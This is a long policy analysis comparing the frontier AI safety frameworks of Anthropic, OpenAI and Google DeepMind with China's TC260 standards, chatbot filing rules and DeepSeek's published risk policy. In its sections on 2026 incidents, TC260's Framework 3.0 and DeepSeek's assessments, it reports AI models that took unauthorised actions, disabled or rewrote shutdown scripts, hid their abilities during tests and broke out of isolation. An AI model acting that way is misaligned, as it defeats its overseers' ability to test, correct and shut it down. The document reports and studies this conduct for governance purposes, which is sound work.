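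The July revision also settled a case that people inside the company had argued about. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but a shortage of chips halves it. Progress then continues at its old pace, and Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady, while the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration. But if AI were doing much of the research, the company's staff might understand less of it even at the old pace. They might also depend on AI for the evidence that the AI is safe, a problem Anthropic raises elsewhere in the policy.

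The current wording is more precise than the 2024 wording, but it leaves out the lower threshold that Anthropic introduced in 2025 as an early warning. A model that could do the work of a junior researcher would have crossed that threshold, whereas now it would have to replace the whole research staff or help double the pace of progress. Anthropic writes that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements "may be sensible". A separate part of the policy covers the main danger behind the lower threshold, which was sabotage by models that the company relies on heavily.

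In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That does not by itself cross Anthropic's threshold, because the company compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, and it considers capabilities as a whole. But the estimate is close enough that the baseline, which Anthropic chooses, could determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

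### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment stayed in the policy until February 2026 and made no exception for what Anthropic's rivals might do.

Version 3.0 split this promise into two sets of precautions. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever other companies do. It recommends the second, more ambitious set for the whole industry, but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

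For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself plans ambitious research projects on security, a complete log of critical development work and regular tests of the model's behaviour. These measures are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to stop a state from stealing the model.

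Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold had been crossed. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had not acted on safety. Finally, one company might be unable to implement some of the safeguards for future models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop a top-priority operation by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

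The last reason only partly explains why Anthropic withdrew its promise, because a company can keep a promise to stop if it lacks a safeguard even when nobody knows how to build one. Anthropic was unwilling to stop while others continued, which is the same problem the two competing firms face. It adds in the policy that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew before the promise had been tested.

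Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the research threshold, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when neither condition holds, which is usually its situation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, the chief executive, as writing in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to its managers.

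Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed these policies closely, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. That is a good answer to complaints about revised tests or thresholds, since nobody could have fixed those details in 2023. It is a weaker answer to complaints about a broken promise to stop, because people value such a promise for the moment when stopping becomes expensive.

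In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models' dangers, its safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it relies on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, it must also describe how it compares with them and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, it set a goal of developing an internal method for breaking through its own filters that would match the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with outside contests run between April and September. A goal with a date and a comparison gives critics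 something definite to check. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and it would have faced only embarrassment for missing it.

### When a rival releases a riskier model

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

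Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's conditions are the easiest for an outsider to check, since the company has to announce that it is lowering its standard. Its promise to remain safer than the rival is weak protection on its own, because OpenAI could give up most of its safeguards and still be safer than a rival that has almost none. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Anthropic has no equivalent rule triggered by a rival's release. Instead, it limits in advance when it promises to delay, and involves the board and the trust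 when its argument relies on rivals' risks.

All three companies thus openly make part of their standard depend on their competitors. This gives critics of self-regulation strong evidence that one company's rule does not constrain a whole industry.

### How the frameworks spread

The White House commitments of July 2023 came two months before Anthropic's policy and were simpler. The companies promised to test and report on their models and to protect them from theft, but they did not promise to set thresholds or to stop if a model crossed one.

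Those elements reached the wider industry at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies made the same promises later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, and no one had penalised the other eight for failing to do so.

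Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and noted that most of their risk management remained voluntary. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents from some developers. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals are reckless, so Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with both the company's promise to governments and its own earlier policy.

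Anthropic claims some credit for this spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the process a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

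The timing fits his account, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But government pressure could also explain it. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Companies probably copied one another partly because they expected ministers to ask about their progress.

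### What graders and reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what the 12 documents commit companies to do. The researchers, then at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published their reasoning and supporting quotations.

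Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found at any of the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
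| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measure that would let an outsider tell whether a risk qualified. This is also the part of a standard that companies have the least authority to set. On governance, the median company scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as a pause, so they could do nothing without breaking their commitments.

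Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure only the written frameworks. A careful company with a short framework would score badly, and a company with an excellent framework might ignore it. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, also helped write the earlier paper that the benchmark comes from. The benchmark compares a young industry with practices that others developed over decades, which may explain why even the leader scored only 34%. It does not explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because at least one competitor has already adopted each practice behind the higher figure. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 revision of its framework, which removed the promise to stop but added regular reports and some outside review, so the score could now be higher or lower.

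A framework can also work less well in practice than its text suggests, and only someone with access to the company can find out. The most detailed of the few outside assessments concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One part of the report considers misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent much of the harm if the company is wrong.

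METR published its review of that part in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This reassurance is uncomfortable because it depends on limits that Anthropic is working to remove, by METR's estimate about twice as fast as a year ago.

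METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers know this because Anthropic gave METR, an outside organisation, fuller access and let it publish its criticism.

Such reviews can also change what a company writes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received an unredacted version in February and a revised one in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision.

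Anthropic still controls much of the review process. It chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval, and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company. It has to commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot delay a release.

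### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic has twice slowed its own work in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became known in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

The second slowdown, the six-week delay announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to give Anthropic time to improve the next model's alignment as well as its security. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

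*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

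These measures are evidence that a company will sometimes restrain itself without a law. Anthropic lost research time and delayed products while its rivals remained free to continue. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. The announcement may not have caused the rise, though. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

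The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial". Both can be right, because six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over a competitor but may hardly change the date at which the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability.

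The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that 14-day waits would delay AI that far surpasses humans by 37 days, and 60-day waits by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

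All these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are better read as a rough scale than as predictions. They also don't account for how Anthropic uses the time. If it uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Lifland's more basic objection is that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. No company could slow development for that long on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate.

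Amodei presented the training delay as a recent decision to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic's written policy allows its managers to make such a decision but would not have required it with competitors so close. The delay therefore depended more on the people now in charge than on the framework, and they, or successors under pressure from shareholders, can reverse the decision.

The dismissals at OpenAI raise a different question, about who may tell outsiders what is happening inside a company. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting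 its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

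Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A developer has good reasons to restrict what its employees disclose, since a careless message could help someone steal a model or attack its users. But an evaluator such as METR depends on candid employees, and a researcher who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may tell it less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Anthropic promises in its policy to protect staff who report breaches and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises are valuable, but they protect only Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic can change them with its board's approval. A law could give researchers at every company the same protection and let someone other than their employer decide whether a disclosure was justified.

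## China: the state writes the standards

Under the American frameworks, a company's executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first test it against requirements from a state committee and submit the results to a regulator, a procedure called filing. The Chinese government already sets safety standards, so China is a useful test of the argument that governments should set them.

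The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Its 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. As Zhang and colleagues explain, providers of such services must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are adequately reliable.

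The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. In April 2025, TC260 issued a national standard on the same subject. Both cover 31 categories of risk. The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have little choice about following it because they must pass the assessment to file.

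Companies help write these requirements. TC260 lists 35 organisations as drafters of the 2024 document, and nearly half are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI. The others include universities, state research bodies and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Chinese companies therefore take positions on safety standards inside a committee, and the public sees the text they agreed on but not what each company argued for.

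### One chatbot from assessment to approval

A Chinese start-up that wants to launch its own general-purpose chatbot has to start meeting the 2024 requirements before it trains the model. It must check each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy" under Chinese content rules. It cannot use information that the authorities block. If it builds the chatbot on another company's model instead, that model must already be on file with the authorities.

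The start-up then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 risks. Eight of the risks concern socialist values and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state, promoting separatism or terrorism, and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as disclosing trade secrets, harm to individuals such as defamation, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

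Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions and each of the others at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of them about socialist values or discrimination. The start-up can divide the other 870 as it likes.

It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The chatbot has to answer nearly all of the second set while avoiding the listed risks, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse every political question.

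| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
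| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

So the chatbot may answer up to 15 out of 300 questions it should refuse. The start-up can run the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. It marks every provision as met, not met or not applicable, and it may use a different safeguard if it can prove the effect is the same. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments must sign the report.

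The start-up submits the report when it files. Officials can use the same requirements as a reference for judging the service. The report may show that the company only partly meets the requirements, provided it explains the failures. TC260 set no limit on how many failures officials may accept, so approval depends on their discretion as well as on the pass marks.

A chatbot can open to the public once its filing is complete. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, according to Chen (2026), *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why China is quiet while Americans argue over AI doom. Chen notes that filing is not quite the same as a licence in Chinese law, but it identifies who is responsible for a service and gives regulators a way to supervise it later.

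After launch, the start-up must employ people to monitor the chatbot and must reassess it after important updates. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the start-up must act, for example by suspending the user's service.

Unlike most Western frameworks, this system has a public number for how much failure is acceptable. But the company writes the test questions and usually runs the tests too, so it could make the questions easy in order to pass. How well the system works depends on how closely officials check.

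The evidence on that is thin. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of the state-run China Academy of Cyberspace Research, describes a mix of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, concedes that China still needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

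*Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, China Chatbot's newsletter account of visits to Chinese developers in 2026, relays a claim from a late-night conversation that the CAC was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. In the newsletter's own tests, models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot discussed sensitive topics such as China's human rights record more readily than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek did. If that is right, the companies have some freedom even on political content, where one would expect officials to be strictest.

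### The safety framework from 1.0 to 3.0

The chatbot requirements are a checklist for a single product. TC260 also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers AI risks of every kind and has come out each September since 2024.

TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, singled it out for its substantial treatment of frontier risks. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle of governance and, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, reorganised the safety guidelines around the whole life of an AI system. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read Version 2.0 as a sign of growing official concern about the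 abuse of open-source models and about losing control of AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, goes further. Its preface describes a self-accelerating trend in which models learn to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI will escape human foresight and control. The framework also cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, argues that such incidents are a reason for China and the United States to open direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information.

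On loss of control, 3.0 mainly demands that AI always remain under human control. TC260 wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure this. Companies are to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. The framework also has separate guidelines for model developers and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. TC260 calls for research into shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risk, which suggests that Chinese officials have not settled on any yet. The same passage makes promoting innovation the first priority.

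None of this binds developers the way filing does. Zhang and colleagues describe versions 1.0 and 2.0 as non-binding guidance, and TC260 presents 3.0 as a continuation that should strengthen consensus on good practice. The guidance still matters because officials may later turn parts of it into mandatory standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy partly through these annual updates.

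The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and the CAC's own technical centre as state bodies that helped TC260 draft version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. It also mentions companies, but does not name them. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements of version 2.0, so it is plausible, but not established, that they contributed again.

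In 3.0, TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design their safety mechanisms unilaterally, with opaque rules that outsiders can hardly audit. A company could answer much of that complaint by publishing its rules and letting outsiders test them.

### Who says that standards are the state's job

Those who think government should set the standards are mainly Chinese officials and state media. China National Radio's report on 3.0 says government departments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build the requirements into their products. The report also lists industry self-discipline as part of the system. It quotes Tang Ning, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, as saying that industry bodies can bring users and security firms together to write group standards and even national ones. These speakers want the state to lead, but none of them says companies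 should keep their views on safety to themselves.

Scholars are more divided about what the state can do. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, has argued with two colleagues that bureaucratic regulators face inherent limits in keeping up with fast technological change. Employees of DeepSeek and Alibaba helped write an article in *Science* that called for a single Chinese AI law to make the rules clearer. Zhang and colleagues cite both works. Supporting a law doesn't prevent a company from publishing its own policy, as DeepSeek did in December 2026.

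Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, had already published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's further development or release. So a Chinese institution was able to publish thresholds much like Anthropic's more than a year before DeepSeek did. But the laboratory is not a commercial developer, and a company might expect less lenient treatment from officials.

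Employees of Chinese companies tend to give more practical reasons for doing little work on extreme risks. China Chatbot reports that technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and said the start-up had too little computing power for its models to need research into the dangers of superintelligence. One was more worried about jobs than about human extinction. Researchers at several companies said they concentrated on the immediate problems of current models.

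According to China Chatbot, companies also face competitive pressure to ship AI agents as fast as possible, while their technicians struggle to constrain the agents. One developer's team had written an internal safety framework that drew on METR's work, so a company's public silence is poor evidence that it has no safety rules.

Political risk is harder to document because people who fear it have reason not to discuss it. Chinese developers depend on the CAC for permission to operate, and companies seemed to assume they should do as much as they can before they get "a tap on the shoulder". Such a company has little to gain from announcing that its next model might help someone build a weapon. This is an inference from the company's incentives, and no company has given it as a reason.

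Chen adds that Chinese AI has had no equivalent of the researchers who left American laboratories and warned the public. Li Yong, a finance specialist whom Chen interviewed, says the focus is on everyday risks because Chinese models are still catching up, which makes the most extreme dangers seem further away. This explains both the regulators' priorities and the companies' silence, even if no one believes that safety standards belong to the state.

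These accounts have limits. China Chatbot reports meetings with only a few people at each company, who were trying to make a good impression. Practice may also have changed since. In September and October 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentioned a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's model Kimi.

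### What companies promise and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in frontier fields, and five more companies signed.

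*《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025) reports that the state-affiliated research institute that runs the alliance's secretariat planned to follow up with disclosure and testing by the signatories. These commitments are voluntary but not quite self-regulation, since an official body organised them and proposed to verify them.

Little of the testing is public. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of those, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

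The count does not show that the companies failed to test. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks, without publishing the results. Every company that files a chatbot with regulators must also give them a report on its tests. The count starts in 2021, before anyone had made any commitments, and treats minor releases and flagship models equally. Many of the 857 models were probably too weak to be dangerous.

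It also does not prove that the signatories broke their word, because the testing promises that Zhang and colleagues quote are to carry out assessments, which a company can do in private. But it does mean that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company kept its promise.

Two other findings suggest that the problem doesn't depend only on how SemiAnalysis counted. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) were among the eight signatories that had not published a framework by December 2025.

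The 2024 requirements oblige a provider to tell users about a chatbot's limitations and the purposes it suits, but not to publish the assessment report it files. Officials can demand an explanation from a company and punish it, which no one could do under the purely voluntary American commitments. But people who use the chatbot, or who might suffer from its misuse, have to trust that officials use these powers.

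### Content and catastrophe

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have asked for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. Chinese law has required an assessment before public launch since 2023, so *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an August 2026 article in the trade publication Compliance Week, is right, at least about the release gate.

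Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and do less to prevent catastrophes. Under the 2024 requirements, companies should pay attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and about its use to write malware or create biological and chemical weapons. But the requirements don't set a question bank or pass mark for these risks, and none of the 31 risks in the assessment is about loss of control.

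The content tests may still catch some dangerous answers. A question about making a nerve agent could fall under terrorism or national security, and a good chatbot would refuse it. But a refusal only shows how the chatbot responds to a direct request. A dangerous-capability test tries to measure what the model could do for a determined attacker who got round its safeguards. The difference is greatest for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, as TC260 notes in 3.0. Most of the leading Chinese developers release such models.

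The pass marks also suit some harms better than others. A chatbot with a 95% refusal rate still answers 15 out of 300 questions that it should have refused. If those answers are insults, the damage is small, but a single workable recipe for a biological weapon could do great harm.

Filing can also come too late. It applies to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally before any official has to look at it. A model that speeds up its developer's own research, or that a spy steals, could do serious damage without ever being released to the public.

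Chinese regulators do more than police political speech. They require labels on AI-generated content, and since July 2026 they have regulated companion chatbots, with rules on emotional dependence and child protection. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's emergency response centre for computer security warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. TC260 had already issued emergency guidelines for generative AI in 2025, with four severity levels for incidents.

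Binding action on frontier risks has lagged behind official concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law, which mentions AI risks, created no new binding duties for developers. According to the newsletter ChinAI, a safety benchmark from a state-affiliated institute covers topics such as power-seeking, but its early 2025 update reported only hallucination rates. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government was still undecided about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

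China has therefore built the procedure that Western executives ask for, but the procedure does not yet include tests for catastrophic risk. Li Yong's explanation is that Chinese models are too far behind for such tests to be urgent, which becomes less convincing as the models improve. The preface to 3.0 suggests that TC260 already takes the danger more seriously than Li's explanation implies.

On the political questions, the government has a stake in the result when it decides which statements harm the image of the state, much as a company does when it judges the safety of its own product. Chinese citizens also cannot vote out the officials who make that decision, so the argument that standards should come from representatives answerable to the public gives these rules little support. The arguments from profit and competition still apply in China, and the CAC has the power to stop developers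 from cutting corners.

### Frameworks under the emergency-response law

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, propose that Beijing address catastrophic risk within its existing system by requiring frontier safety frameworks as part of emergency preparedness. The government took a step in this direction in February 2025, when its national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

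The Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. A safety framework would serve the first phase, because the developer writes it before any danger appears. Regular tests for dangerous abilities would serve the second by giving early warning, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

The proposal would add two requirements to filing. A developer would have to keep a safety framework among its required records that lists several capability thresholds above its current model's level and the safeguards it would add at each. It would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the evaluations Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at thresholds the state sets.

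This would be a modest change for a government that already makes companies test their chatbots against thousands of questions. It would give the CAC a reason to look at a model's abilities as well as its answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that officials might make the requirements too rigid, that companies might report too little, and that such tests may miss dangers nobody has anticipated.

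The proposal is less clear about whether the public would see a company's framework. Zhang and colleagues write of developers announcing their tests and thresholds, but only the regulator would see a framework kept in a company's filing records. If Beijing wanted researchers and foreign governments to be able to check the framework and the test results, it would have to explicitly require developers to publish both.

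## DeepSeek's published risk policy

Chinese law does not require developers to publish a safety framework, but DeepSeek put one on its website on 3 December 2026. The company titled the 12-page document a summary of its "AI systemic risk management policy", which implies that it has a longer, unpublished version. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. The fullest press account is Cheng (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidx about DeepSeek's decision that not every model can be open.

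DeepSeek releases most of its models as open weights and intends to continue. It argues that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and lets customers keep their data on their own machines. Because it cannot recall downloaded weights, most of the policy concerns the decision to release them.

### Separate assessments for downloads and hosted services

DeepSeek offers its models as downloads and as a hosted service, which people can use on its website or connect to other software through an application programming interface (API). It assesses the two separately, so a model that passes for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download. Liu Xiaojie (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. Before releasing any model for download, DeepSeek therefore tests it without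 those filters in all four risk areas.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Evaluators who tested only the hosted version, which has the filters, would have seen this behavior less than a third as often.

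In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that type of release make the risk acceptable. Liu, for example, distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. A model's lack of inclination is less reassuring when its weights are open, because users can retrain it to do what it previously avoided.

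The evaluators then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record how uncertain they are and why. They also record how much the model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the cumulative total. Recording the cumulative contribution is a good way to catch a steady rise in total risk that many small additions could hide, provided that somebody acts on the total.

### The three tiers

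DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest publicly downloadable model from any other company and with other companies' leading closed models, which people can use only through their makers' services.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
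| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one candidate, because a user who downloads the model cannot simply undo that.

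If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It can pause it, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area rather than by a model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible because a model with mediocre general scores could still be the best available tool for one kind of attack.

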